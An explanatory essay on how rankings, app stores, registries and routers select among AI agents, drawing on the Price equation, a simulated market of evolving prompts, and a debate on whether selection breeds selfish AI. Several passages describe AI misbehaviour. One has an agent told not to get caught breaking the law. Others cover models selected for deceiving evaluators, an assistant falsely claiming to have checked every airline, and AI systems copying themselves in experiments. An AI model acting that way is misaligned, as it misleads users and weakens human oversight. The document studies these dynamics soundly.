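# How Ranking, Placement and Routing Select Which AI Agents Survive

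## How people and software find AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking steps and using tools. Asked to plan a weekend in Lisbon, an agent can search for flights, compare hotels and pay for a room, whereas a plain chatbot can only advise the traveller on how to do it. More agents exist than anyone could try. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mentions one public list with over 600 entries. In practice, people see the few that an app store, a search page or another program shows them.

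A discovery system is any system that decides which agents, models or tools someone sees or gets. Examples include app stores, registries (catalogues of tools and add-ons), leaderboards (public rankings of models or agents) and routers (software that sends each request to one model or another). The chooser is whoever picks from what the system offers, and may be a person, a company or another AI model. Agents that choosers pick bring in users and money, and rivals imitate them. Developers change the others or shut them down. So a rule for ordering a list may, over months and years, influence which agents exist and how they behave.

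### The agent, the model and the tools

People use the word "agent" loosely. The programmer Simon Willison crowdsourced 211 definitions on Twitter, which an AI model sorted into 13 groups. He settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* similarly distinguishes agents, in which the model picks each next step, from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance.

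An agent is built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot look up a fare by itself, so the developer gives it a list of tools, which are separate programs such as a flight search, a calendar or a payment service. The developer also gives it a description of each tool and a prompt, which is a set of standing instructions about how to behave. When a request arrives, the model writes a call to one of the tools ("search flights, Berlin to Lisbon, 12 March"). The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which reads it and writes the next call. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches its step limit.

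Staufer and colleagues used a stricter test to decide which products to catalogue. To be included in their index, an agent must work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in the world, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. At the end of 2025, thirty widely used products met these and some further conditions: 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 platforms for automating office work. Nearly all of them ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Two competing agents may therefore use the same model and differ only in their prompts, tools, prices, names and descriptions.

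### A travel assistant from release to withdrawal

Suppose a small company builds a travel-booking assistant. It is an agent in Willison's sense, though the index would exclude it because it serves a single domain. Real travel companies are already in this market. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT* lists Expedia and Booking.com among the first partners when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to other companies' apps, and PhocusWire, a travel trade publication, described the move as a new distribution channel for travel.

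The company first uses a discovery system before it has a product, when it has to pick a model. An engineer looks at a leaderboard, which may rank models by test scores or by people's votes between pairs of answers. The votes are an imperfect guide to what customers will do later. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that voters see anonymous answers, so they never build up the loyalties and habits that real customers have.

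Running every request on the strongest model would be expensive, so the engineer adds a router. Anthropic gives the example of sending easy, common questions to a small, cheap model (Claude Haiku 4.5) and hard or unusual ones to a more capable model (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The router sends a question about check-in times to the small model and a request for a three-city trip with a wheelchair user to the more capable one. Software now makes this choice, possibly without the traveller ever knowing.

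The assistant also needs a flight search and a payment service, and the engineer finds them in a registry. Registries list whole agents too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent registry as a directory service that indexes "Agent Cards", short descriptions of what each agent does, and lets software search them. So the travel assistant can use services from one registry and be listed in another. In *TessIndex* (2026), a design for such a registry, people can look up agents by name and apply some filters, while software that assigns tasks can submit a request in ordinary language and get back a ranked set of candidates. Registry designers decide what the ranking should reward. The registry in *AgentHub* (2025) would favor agents with recent evidence of what they can do, instead of defaulting to measures of popularity.

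The company then puts its assistant on sale in a phone's app store, where people choose apps by looking at a chart or searching. Agents already compete at the top of those charts. *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app* (Hall, 2026) reported on 18 September that an agent had become the top free iPhone app in the United States. The company also submits its assistant to ChatGPT, which accounts for some of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). People can browse or search ChatGPT's directory of add-ons, which OpenAI has called apps and, more recently, plugins. ChatGPT also recommends them automatically during conversations, according to *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026).

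Inside a ChatGPT conversation, the travel assistant is a tool, and ChatGPT's model decides whether to call it. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata*, a guide for developers, explains that ChatGPT makes this choice based on a tool's name and description, and recommends descriptions that begin "Use this when…". Such a description does not guarantee that the tool will be called. In *Golden prompt set for ChatGPT Apps*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that an app for booking trips appears when someone types its name but rarely when someone writes "I want to book a trip". The same app worked in a separate testing program. One complaint does not show how common the problem is, but an agent in that position is nearly invisible to anyone who has not already heard of it.

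Large companies can also pay to be seen. Expedia placed more advertising on ChatGPT than any other company in the third quarter of 2026, and Booking Holdings came third, according to Sensor Tower figures that 吳 (2026) reported in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*.

The same assistant could succeed or fail from here. If a few early travellers book quickly and come back, the directory might give it a better place, which would bring in more users. The company would then hire more engineers, and rivals would copy the assistant's habit of quoting fares with luggage included. But if ChatGPT seldom calls the assistant in its first weeks, the company might rewrite the description, try a cheaper model, run short of money and close the service.

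### The loop in five steps

Both endings come out of the same cycle.

1. A discovery system shows some options and leaves out or buries the rest.
2. Choosers pick. They may weigh several things at once, and Kim and colleagues suggest modelling a user's satisfaction with an agent as $\alpha Q - \beta C - \gamma L$, where $Q$ is the quality of the answer, $C$ its cost, $L$ the waiting time, and the Greek letters stand for how much this particular user cares about each.
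3. The operator of the system measures use. Installs, ratings, votes, price and speed can all serve as ranking signals, meaning measured quantities that put options in order. Adding up the choices also gives each agent's market share, the fraction of all use, requests or installs that goes to it.
4. The measurements change the ranking, and with it what the next choosers see.
5. Developers respond. They adjust their agents, imitate the ones that are doing well, or give up.

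OpenAI's publications describe most of this cycle for ChatGPT. *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025) describes experiments with suggesting apps based on the conversation, the user's preferences and "app usage patterns" (steps 3 and 4). It adds that apps that "resonate with users" might get a more prominent place or a recommendation, but does not explain how OpenAI would measure resonance. For step 5, the company's guide tells developers to assemble a set of test requests, change one part of a description at a time, record which tool the model picks, and review the figures weekly once the tool is live. The ranking rule also changes. *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026) reported after OpenAI's September 2026 conference that the company was reworking how it orders and recommends plugins in the directory and in conversations.

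The cycle exerts a selection pressure when choosers and developers consistently keep, use or copy variants with some trait more than variants without it. Selection requires agents to differ in ways that affect their success and carry over from one round to the next. Without such differences, agents can still rise and fall, but for no lasting reason.

### What carries over

Several things can last from one round to the next, and one can last without the others. The most visible is the product. If the company swaps the travel assistant's model, the assistant keeps its name, reviews and customers, so a good rating earned with last year's model can continue to attract people to this year's. A model version can also persist across many products at once. Nearly all the leading agents run on three model families, so a gain for one agent is usually a gain for one of three suppliers, and when a supplier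 retires a version, every agent that uses it has to change.

Prompts are easier to move because they are only text. A developer who has found wording that gets travellers to complete their bookings can paste it into the next product or use it with a competitor's model.

An agent's behaviour spreads furthest because a rival can copy it without seeing any prompt or code. Shipper tested Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, and found that they would look familiar to anyone who had used similar agents such as OpenClaw, Muse, Instinct or Grok Bots. Hall reported that Muse had reached the top of the iPhone chart only eleven days before the launch, which was too late for OpenAI to have built Dots in response. The similarity is evidence that developers converge on a behaviour, but it does not establish whether any chart or store caused them to.

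A company can keep pursuing an idea even when its early products are weak. Every's *Vibe Check* on OpenAI's 2025 conference described the apps in ChatGPT as the company's third attempt at an app store. The first, a set of plugins in March 2023, attracted few users. The second was a store for customised versions of ChatGPT. Someone tracking only products would have recorded a failure in 2023, but by September 2026 OpenAI was aiming to reposition all of ChatGPT as an app store, according to CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026).

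### Engagement and endorsed value

Step 3 of the loop mostly measures engagement, which means observed use (clicks, messages, time spent and return visits). A person would want it to measure something closer to endorsed value, which is what users would say an agent was worth to them if they were informed and had thought about it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the difference between what people consume and what they want with a party guest who stands next to a bowl of potato chips and soon eats nearly all of them. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The bowl looks the same in both cases, so a kind host who goes by the bowl alone may make things worse by refilling it. With a bowl of salad, refilling would probably have been fine. Consumption is sometimes a good guide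 to what people want, but it is hard to know when. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can make the host's mistake.

Usage figures can be a poor guide to whether a travel assistant's customers are satisfied. A traveller might send forty messages because they are enjoying planning a trip, or because the assistant keeps losing the dates. Another who books in two minutes and doesn't return until the following summer may be the company's most satisfied customer, but will appear to have lapsed in the weekly figures.

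Even if engagement were no problem, the loop might not keep the agents that serve users best, meaning those highest in endorsed value. Kim and colleagues ran a small simulation in which users cared only about correct answers. They gave seven AI models 500 factual questions and scored them in the ordinary way. They then let ten simulated users put the same questions to models of their choice, with only six of the models available at first. Each user mostly picked models that had answered correctly before, occasionally tried another, and revised its preferences after every answer.

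The resulting market shares did not follow the test scores. In one scenario, OpenAI's GPT-OSS had the lowest score of the six models (14.4) but received 12.8% of the requests, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 16.8 and received 8.6%. With ten users, a few lucky early answers could account for this gap, though early luck that keeps steering later choices would be a concern in a real store. The loop was better at favoring the strongest model. In the other scenario, that model, Alibaba's Qwen3, received 57.8% of the requests in the second half of the run, when all seven models were available. Kim and colleagues treat this as a distortion because a share proportional to its score would have been 28.9%. That seems the wrong standard for users, since people who want correct answers are best served by sending every question to the model most likely to give one.

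Unlike travellers, the simulated users also learned after each answer whether it was right. Someone whose assistant books a flight for €240 rarely finds out that there was a seat for €190. That person may give the assistant five stars and use it again next year, and both will count in its favour.

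## When ranking amounts to selection

If thousands of travellers give five stars to assistants that missed a cheaper seat, assistants that stop at the first acceptable fare may spread and displace those that keep looking. Evolutionary biologists have a test for whether such a process counts as selection, and an equation for how much it changes a population in one round. Both apply to software as well as animals. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have been arguing since 2023 about a separate question, whether selection among AI agents is dangerous.

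### Lewontin's three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin published the test for natural selection in 1970, and Boudry and Friederich quote its three conditions in *The Selfish Machine?*. Individuals in a population must differ (variation), different kinds of individual must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that caused those different rates (heredity). Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets all three. Boudry and Friederich, both philosophers, accept this, though they dispute most of his conclusions.

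In animals, variation comes largely from copying errors and the shuffling of genes. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so agents differ mainly because people change them on purpose. A developer rewrites a prompt, adds a tool or moves to a cheaper model. Customers make changes too. Hendrycks imagined one company telling its agent "don't break the law" and another telling its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) also lists fine-tuning (further training on new examples), merging two models, and agents that modify themselves.

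Agents can inherit traits in several ways besides pasted prompts. A developer can fork an agent by copying its code and developing the copy separately. The lecture slides *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) group the routes of inheritance into copying, modification and imitation. Modification includes fine-tuning a model and training a new one from scratch with an architecture and data that worked before. Developers can also train one model on another's outputs, and the new model picks up some of the old one's behaviors, possibly including some that nobody meant to pass on.

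Boudry and Friederich object that this borrowing mixes the lines of descent. Animals mostly inherit from their parents, whereas companies take ideas from any competitor, and they think natural selection explains less as this mixing increases. Borrowing does make an agent's descendants harder to count, but travellers are affected by whether a habit spreads, and borrowing makes it spread faster.

The measure of survival depends on what is being tracked. For a prompt, it is the number of copies in use, and for a model version, it is the number of products that run on it. For a ranked product, the convenient measure is use, counted in installs or requests. An agent's reproduction rate is then the factor by which that count grows from one round to the next, so a rate of 1.5 turns 100 requests into 150.

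An agent's growth can also be due to luck. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose work Boudry and Friederich draw on, grades evolving populations partly by how much success depends on an individual's own features. If an agent grew because it launched in a quiet week or because an early lead compounded, its copies won't inherit the reasons for its high reproduction rate. Selection is weak in a store where most growth is of this kind, even if some agents grow much more than others.

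The three conditions are easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich point out that ordinary markets meet them too, because products vary, new products descend from old ones, and customers' purchases decide which lines continue. Phones and running shoes meet the conditions, so meeting them doesn't show whether AI agents will get better or worse for their users.

### The Price equation

For that, one has to know how growth is related to what users value. George Price published the equation for this in the early 1970s, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that suits software. Let $x_i$ be the share of all use that goes to agent $i$, $f_i$ its reproduction rate, and $\bar f$ the average rate. After one round, the agent's share is $x_i f_i/\bar f$. Let $z_i$ be any trait one can put a number on, such as endorsed value, and let $z_i'$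 be the average of that trait among the agent's successors. Subtracting the old population average from the new one gives

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \sum_i \frac{x_i f_i}{\bar f}\,(z_i' - z_i).$$

The change in the trait's average is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term. The selection term is the covariance between relative growth and the trait, which is positive when faster-growing agents tend to have more of the trait and negative when they tend to have less. The transmission term is the average change in the trait as developers copy or update agents.

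Suppose three travel assistants start with equal shares and customers reward speed. Assistant A books the first acceptable fare in seconds, C searches slowly and thoroughly, and B is in between.

| Assistant | Share before | Reproduction rate | Endorsed value | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/3 | 1.0 | 4 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.5 | 6 | 1/6 |

The average rate is 1 and the average value is 4. Multiplying each assistant's rate by its value gives 3, 4 and 3, which average 3.33. The covariance is therefore 3.33 − (1 × 4) = −0.67. The average value falls from 4 to 3.33 in one round, even though no assistant got worse and nobody intended the decline.

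If the rates and values stay the same, the average falls again in the second round, to 2.86, and keeps falling towards 2 as A takes over. Meanwhile the average reproduction rate rises, from 1.0 to 1.17 after the first round, so an operator who tracked only growth would think the store was improving. Harris shows that when the agents themselves don't change, the average rate always goes up by the variance of the rates divided by their average. This is a version of a result that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

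The example leaves out the transmission term. If every developer improved their assistant by half a point between rounds, the average would end the first round at 3.83. An improvement of more than 0.67 would outweigh the selection term. AI models have been improving fast, so users may well find their agents better every year even in a store that selects against better ones. Those agents would still be worse than the ones users would have had under a better rule.

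The Price equation only describes the change, so it holds exactly even if A grew by luck. *From episodes to populations*, a paper on evolutionary explanation, describes the equation as a way to diagnose selection rather than a cause of it, because the covariance must be recalculated each generation. A single negative covariance among three assistants could be an accident, but negative values round after round, across many agents, would be evidence of a selection pressure.

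### Twenty agents in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a payment rule alone could change how a population of agents behaves. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for submitting an answer, right or wrong.

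Each agent began with 1,000 units. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors were free, but the agent paid one unit for each token it wrote. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace a bankrupt agent, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the survivor's prompt "with variation". Some experiments train agents or let them revise their own instructions, but the agents in this one had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule, so they could not plan around it.

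To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market and use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. The starting agents were right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens per answer, so at that rate the average agent would go bankrupt in about five rounds in either market. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, and the averages were as follows.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
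|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The agents inherited only prompts, so reading the prompts shows what evolved. Late prompts in the first market included "Double-check your calculations" and "Work through each problem step by step". Late prompts in the second included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

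A model asked to vary a prompt may tend to make it longer and more careful, which would raise accuracy without any selection. To test for this, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition with no money, in which the software removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewrites of other random agents. This isolates the transmission term of the Price equation. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs that could be chance. Some of the improvement in the market that fined errors may therefore have come from rewriting, but probably not much, since that market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, against two in the neutral condition. In the market where agents paid for tokens, selection brought accuracy down to 10% despite any improvement from rewriting. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception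 is the rise in token use where errors were fined, which did not differ reliably from the neutral condition.

The market that charged for tokens neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. Accuracy fell there because it and token use are correlated traits, which change together under selection because they have a common basis. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could do a long multiplication reliably only by writing out the steps, which used more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so it came from the model and not from either market. An agent with a calculator would probably not show this link, because it could answer correctly with few tokens.

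Charging for tokens also removed most of the variety. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. Chance explains some of this loss, since the neutral condition lost an average of 13 of its 20 lineages without any selection, but none of its runs ended with only one. If the operator later changes the rule, a population in which 93% of agents come from one ancestor has little existing variation to select from and would depend on new variation from rewriting.

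Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents like these, which get sums wrong, would do badly wherever someone checks the work. They point out that for many tasks nobody checks or nobody can, as with the traveller who never hears about the €190 seat. The design was also limited to one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers tuned the number of rounds, the population size and the rewriting instruction in a pilot. No market charged for both tokens and errors, as most real customers in effect would. The agents never traded or communicated, and no customers chose between them.

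Agents built on another model might also evolve differently. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which agents played a game of giving over ten generations and the more successful half of each generation survived. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. So the 2026 result establishes that a simple rule can ruin a trait that isn't part of the rule, but it doesn't estimate how strong the effect is in any real store.

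### Selfish machines or domesticated ones

Hendrycks expected competition between companies, and between countries, to give AI agents control over more and more decisions, and he expected the agents that spread furthest to be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI that puts people out of work is selfish even if it has no malice and no idea what a human is.

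An agent instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed only to avoid getting caught. The two usually act alike, but breaking the law is occasionally advantageous, and then the second agent does better. Companies that use it outperform their competitors, who then copy them. Hendrycks concluded that it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs, because less altruistic AIs would outcompete them.

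Boudry and Friederich reply that "natural selection" changes its meaning halfway through this argument. In Lewontin's minimal sense, it includes dog breeding, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing dogs that threatened people or not letting them breed. They argue that the link between selection and selfishness holds for blind selection, where no intelligent agent is choosing. Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix, arguing that it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory but think the difference is decisive for predicting whether AIs will be selfish.

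Boudry and Friederich suggest domestication as a better comparison. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that standard AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill, much as some people breed dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also grant that AIs which escaped human control and copied themselves for many generations would be a grave danger.

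The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They write that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

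Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are less comfortable about breeding AI than Boudry and Friederich are. A figure from their article, which appears in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, shows that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect their ability to control them, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive capacity, which may weaken their control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that there is a single breeder. Where anyone can copy and modify an agent, many users, hobbyists and competitors do the selecting, which they think looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Whatever an AI company selects for, downstream platforms may select for engagement, virality or skill at evading filters.

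Boudry answered each point in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which Quillette also published in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. Boudry argued that chess programs now play far better than the best humans and are no harder to control. Selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding, as it was when medieval farmers developed their crops, and this diversity makes it less likely that one type of AI will win everywhere. Boudry agreed that platforms might select for engagement and do harm, and compared the result to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. But Boudry attributed the harm to people seeking profit, and so thought that calling the product "selfish" explains nothing.

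The exchange continued in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argued that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which is a poor way to find rare catastrophic failures. They added that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without being explicitly told to, and that this copying, though not a product of evolution, makes the move to an ecosystem possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that breeders judged animals by outward behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also denied that language models deceive in the biologist's sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the trick works, he argued, but a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

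That last claim seems wrong for agents that compete in a ranking. If customers give higher ratings to an assistant that falsely tells them it has checked every airline, and the store promotes assistants with high ratings, then the false claim helps the assistant spread and gives rivals a reason to copy it. Harris studied this kind of selection in a simple model in which humans decide how much computing power each AI's descendants get. An AI's fitness is the sum of two contributions that vary independently, one from real capability and one from deceiving the evaluators. If fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some minimum chance of leaving an exact copy that goes on copying itself, then both contributions approach the highest levels the population can reach. These assumptions are strong, and AI companies do retrain models when they catch them deceiving people, as Boudry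 notes. But the result doesn't depend on any AI escaping human control.

### Which scenario a store resembles

By the usual test of domestication, stores and routers are breeder scenarios. People write the ranking rule, can change it overnight, and can remove an agent they dislike. Rana and Singh propose checking AI systems for five properties that together form an evolutionary loop. The travel assistant has most of them. Its prompt persists, its developer rewrites it, whether it continues depends on its market performance, and it can act on the outside world through a payment service. It lacks the first property on their list, the ability to copy itself without a person. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical model in which AI behaviour is heritable, acknowledges the same gap between theory and practice, in that the organisations that develop and deploy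 AI may be doing the selecting.

Registries of freely shared prompts and code are closer to an ecosystem, because the operator can delete an entry but cannot recall the copies people have already made, and may not know how many there are. But people still decide whether to use those copies.

However, a breeder who controls reproduction can still get unexpected results. Darwin wrote of "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals or plants without planning the resulting breed, and treated it as a halfway case between deliberate breeding and nature. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species return to the wild, likewise attributes domestication to both deliberate choice and unintended effects. Boudry and Friederich note that breeders who knew nothing of the underlying genetics sometimes made potatoes poisonous, which is in tension with their generally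 reassuring argument.

This describes a store or a router better than either "breeder" or "ecosystem" does. An operator who promotes assistants that complete bookings quickly, intending to save travellers time, may end up with assistants that stop at the first fare they find. A router that sends every request to the cheapest model that passes a quality check applies a rule much like the charge on tokens. The check protects only the qualities it measures, so others can deteriorate if that saves money.

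Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, dislikes biological metaphors for engineered systems because their builders have a responsibility for them that nobody has for true evolution. This is a good reason not to excuse a store full of bad agents as a product of nature. The Price equation still applies, however, because its result does not depend on who is responsible.

The comparison with breeding is reassuring only to the extent that the breeder notices when something goes wrong. Boudry and Friederich's best evidence that competition can make a technology safer is aviation, where airlines compete on safety and an accident can ruin one. Pan Am went bankrupt, partly because of legal settlements, after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its security failures. But a failure such as an overpriced ticket gets almost none of the publicity that a plane crash does.

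Harris suggests judging AIs by objective tasks instead of human opinion, so that they no longer benefit from deceiving the judges. That should help against the assistant that lies about checking every airline. It would not have preserved accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' second market, where the token count was objective but did not measure accuracy. An operator who wants to know what a ranking is selecting for needs a second measurement that the ranking does not use. A store could show a sample of customers the cheaper fares some months later, ask what each assistant had been worth to them, and compare their answers with how fast each assistant had grown.

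## How popularity feeds on itself

Some agents gain users mainly because they already have many. A travel assistant with many users appears higher in charts, collects more reviews and looks like the safe choice, which brings in more users. Sociologists use the term "cumulative advantage" for this process, in which an early lead produces a larger one later. It can strengthen selection by turning a small difference in what users like into a large difference in market share, but it can also outweigh selection if the early lead was luck. Which happens depends largely on how strongly each new user responds to the choices of earlier ones.

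### A rule for the next user

Suppose the chance that the next user picks agent $i$ is proportional to its quality, $q_i$, times its current number of users, $n_i$, raised to a power $g$:

$$P(i) = \frac{q_i\, n_i^{\,g}}{\sum_j q_j\, n_j^{\,g}}$$

Quality here means how attractive the agent is to choosers when popularity is equal, which may not match its endorsed value. If $g = 0$, users ignore popularity. If $g = 1$, an agent with twice as many users as an equally good rival is twice as likely to get the next user, and if $g = 2$ it is four times as likely. Users never leave in this model, so the model fits download counts better than subscriptions.

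*Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) works out where this rule leads. When $g$ is below 1, market shares settle at the point where each agent's share equals its chance of getting the next user. Writing $s_i$ for the share, that means $s_i$ is proportional to $q_i s_i^{\,g}$, and rearranging gives

$$s_i = \frac{q_i^{1/(1-g)}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/(1-g)}}.$$

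Suppose 60% of travellers would pick the better of two assistants if they knew nothing about its popularity. The better assistant ends up with 69% of the market when $g = 0.5$, 88% when $g = 0.8$, and 98% when $g = 0.9$. In this range, popularity exaggerates users' preferences, but the better assistant always finishes ahead and early luck doesn't affect the final shares.

A product that starts behind can take a long time to catch up, though. In *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, Oliveira calculated how long this takes when two equally good products compete for customers. With $g = 0.25$, the time grows with the cube of the number of customers at the start, so doubling that number makes the wait about eight times as long.

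At $g = 1$ the better agent still wins, and now it takes the whole market, but this may take a very long time. If one assistant is 10% better than another and each starts with one user, the better one will typically have only about four million users by the time the worse one has a million. Luck in the first few choices can easily outweigh that fourfold difference.

When $g$ is above 1, the worse agent can win outright. With $g = 2$ and the same 60–40 preference, the better assistant needs at least 40% of existing users for its share to keep growing. If early luck pushes it well below that, its share will usually shrink towards zero. Oliveira describes a stronger result for this range, in which one product gets every new customer after some point. A second paper, Oliveira's *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, proves that between equally good products, one that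 has a clear majority once the market is large will very probably stay in the lead.

A concentrated install chart cannot show which of these regimes produced it. An agent with an 88% share might be one that most people would have picked anyway, or one that was lucky early on.

### Two identical agents

Consider the case where $g = 1$ and agents A and B have equal quality and start with one user each. The first newcomer is equally likely to pick A or B. If that newcomer picks A, then A has two of the three users, so the second newcomer picks A with probability 2/3. The probability that both newcomers pick A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability that both pick B is also 1/3, which leaves a probability of 1/3 that each agent gains one.

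Every split remains equally likely as more users arrive. After $n$ newcomers, any particular order of choices in which A gets $k$ of them has probability $k!(n-k)!/(n+1)!$. There are $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ such orders, and multiplying the two gives $1/(n+1)$, whatever $k$ is. A has a 10% chance of ending with over 90% of users, and so does B, so the chance that one of them does is 20%. Half the time, one agent finishes with more than three times as many users as the other.

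If 1,000 newcomers had chosen by coin toss instead, each agent would almost certainly have attracted between 45% and 55% of them. Nothing about the agents explains the difference, so studying the winner would not reveal why it won.

Luck matters most at the beginning. If each agent had started with 100 users instead of one, then 95% of the time the final split would be within about 7 percentage points of even. An operator worried about luck should therefore pay most attention to how the store treats agents in their first days.

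### Music Lab

Nobody can rerun a real app store to see whether the same agent would win again, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts showed in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) that a small music market can be rerun. Their 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, saw a list of 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to as many as they liked, rate them and download them.

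Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Each song's share of this independent group's downloads served as the measure of its quality. Other participants belonged to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier members of the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and downloads in one world did not affect the counts in another. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order, while the second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

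In both experiments, success was more unequally distributed among songs in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and different songs did well in different worlds. Both effects were larger with the ordered column. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues concluded that experts fail to predict hits partly because the hits aren't determined until people start choosing.

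In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed participants false popularity counts for songs. After a start-up period, they inverted the counts so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. Among 12,207 participants, false popularity became real for most songs, which they called a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Why people tend to recover

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed these experiments and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Popularity moved closer to quality over time, which should not happen if early luck locks a market in. Van de Rijt split the downloads in each of the 16 original worlds into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half with the independent group's ranking. The correlation was higher in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment, the average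 rose from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 expected if nobody had seen any counts. In the second, which used the ordered column, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still short of the 0.75 expected without counts.

Even the upside-down market was recovering, as the worse song's advantage shrank in all 20 pairs where the swap had favoured it. This is compatible with the self-fulfilling prophecies, because false popularity can win a song many extra downloads without keeping it ahead forever.

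Lock-in requires the next person's chance of picking the worse option to be at least as high as its current share. Suppose only 15% of people would naturally pick it, but by accident 95% of early choosers did. If the next group gives equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's choices, 55% of them pick it. The group after that sees a smaller majority and follows it less. For two equally good options, the model produces this kind of recovery whenever $g$ is below 1.

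An earlier field experiment that van de Rijt reviews allows a rough estimate of $g$. Researchers randomly gave new crowdfunding projects either one donation or four. The projects given four went on to attract 1.91 times as many donations as those given one. Since $4^{0.47} = 1.91$, this corresponds to a $g$ of about 0.47. The difference was not statistically significant, so the true value could be lower still.

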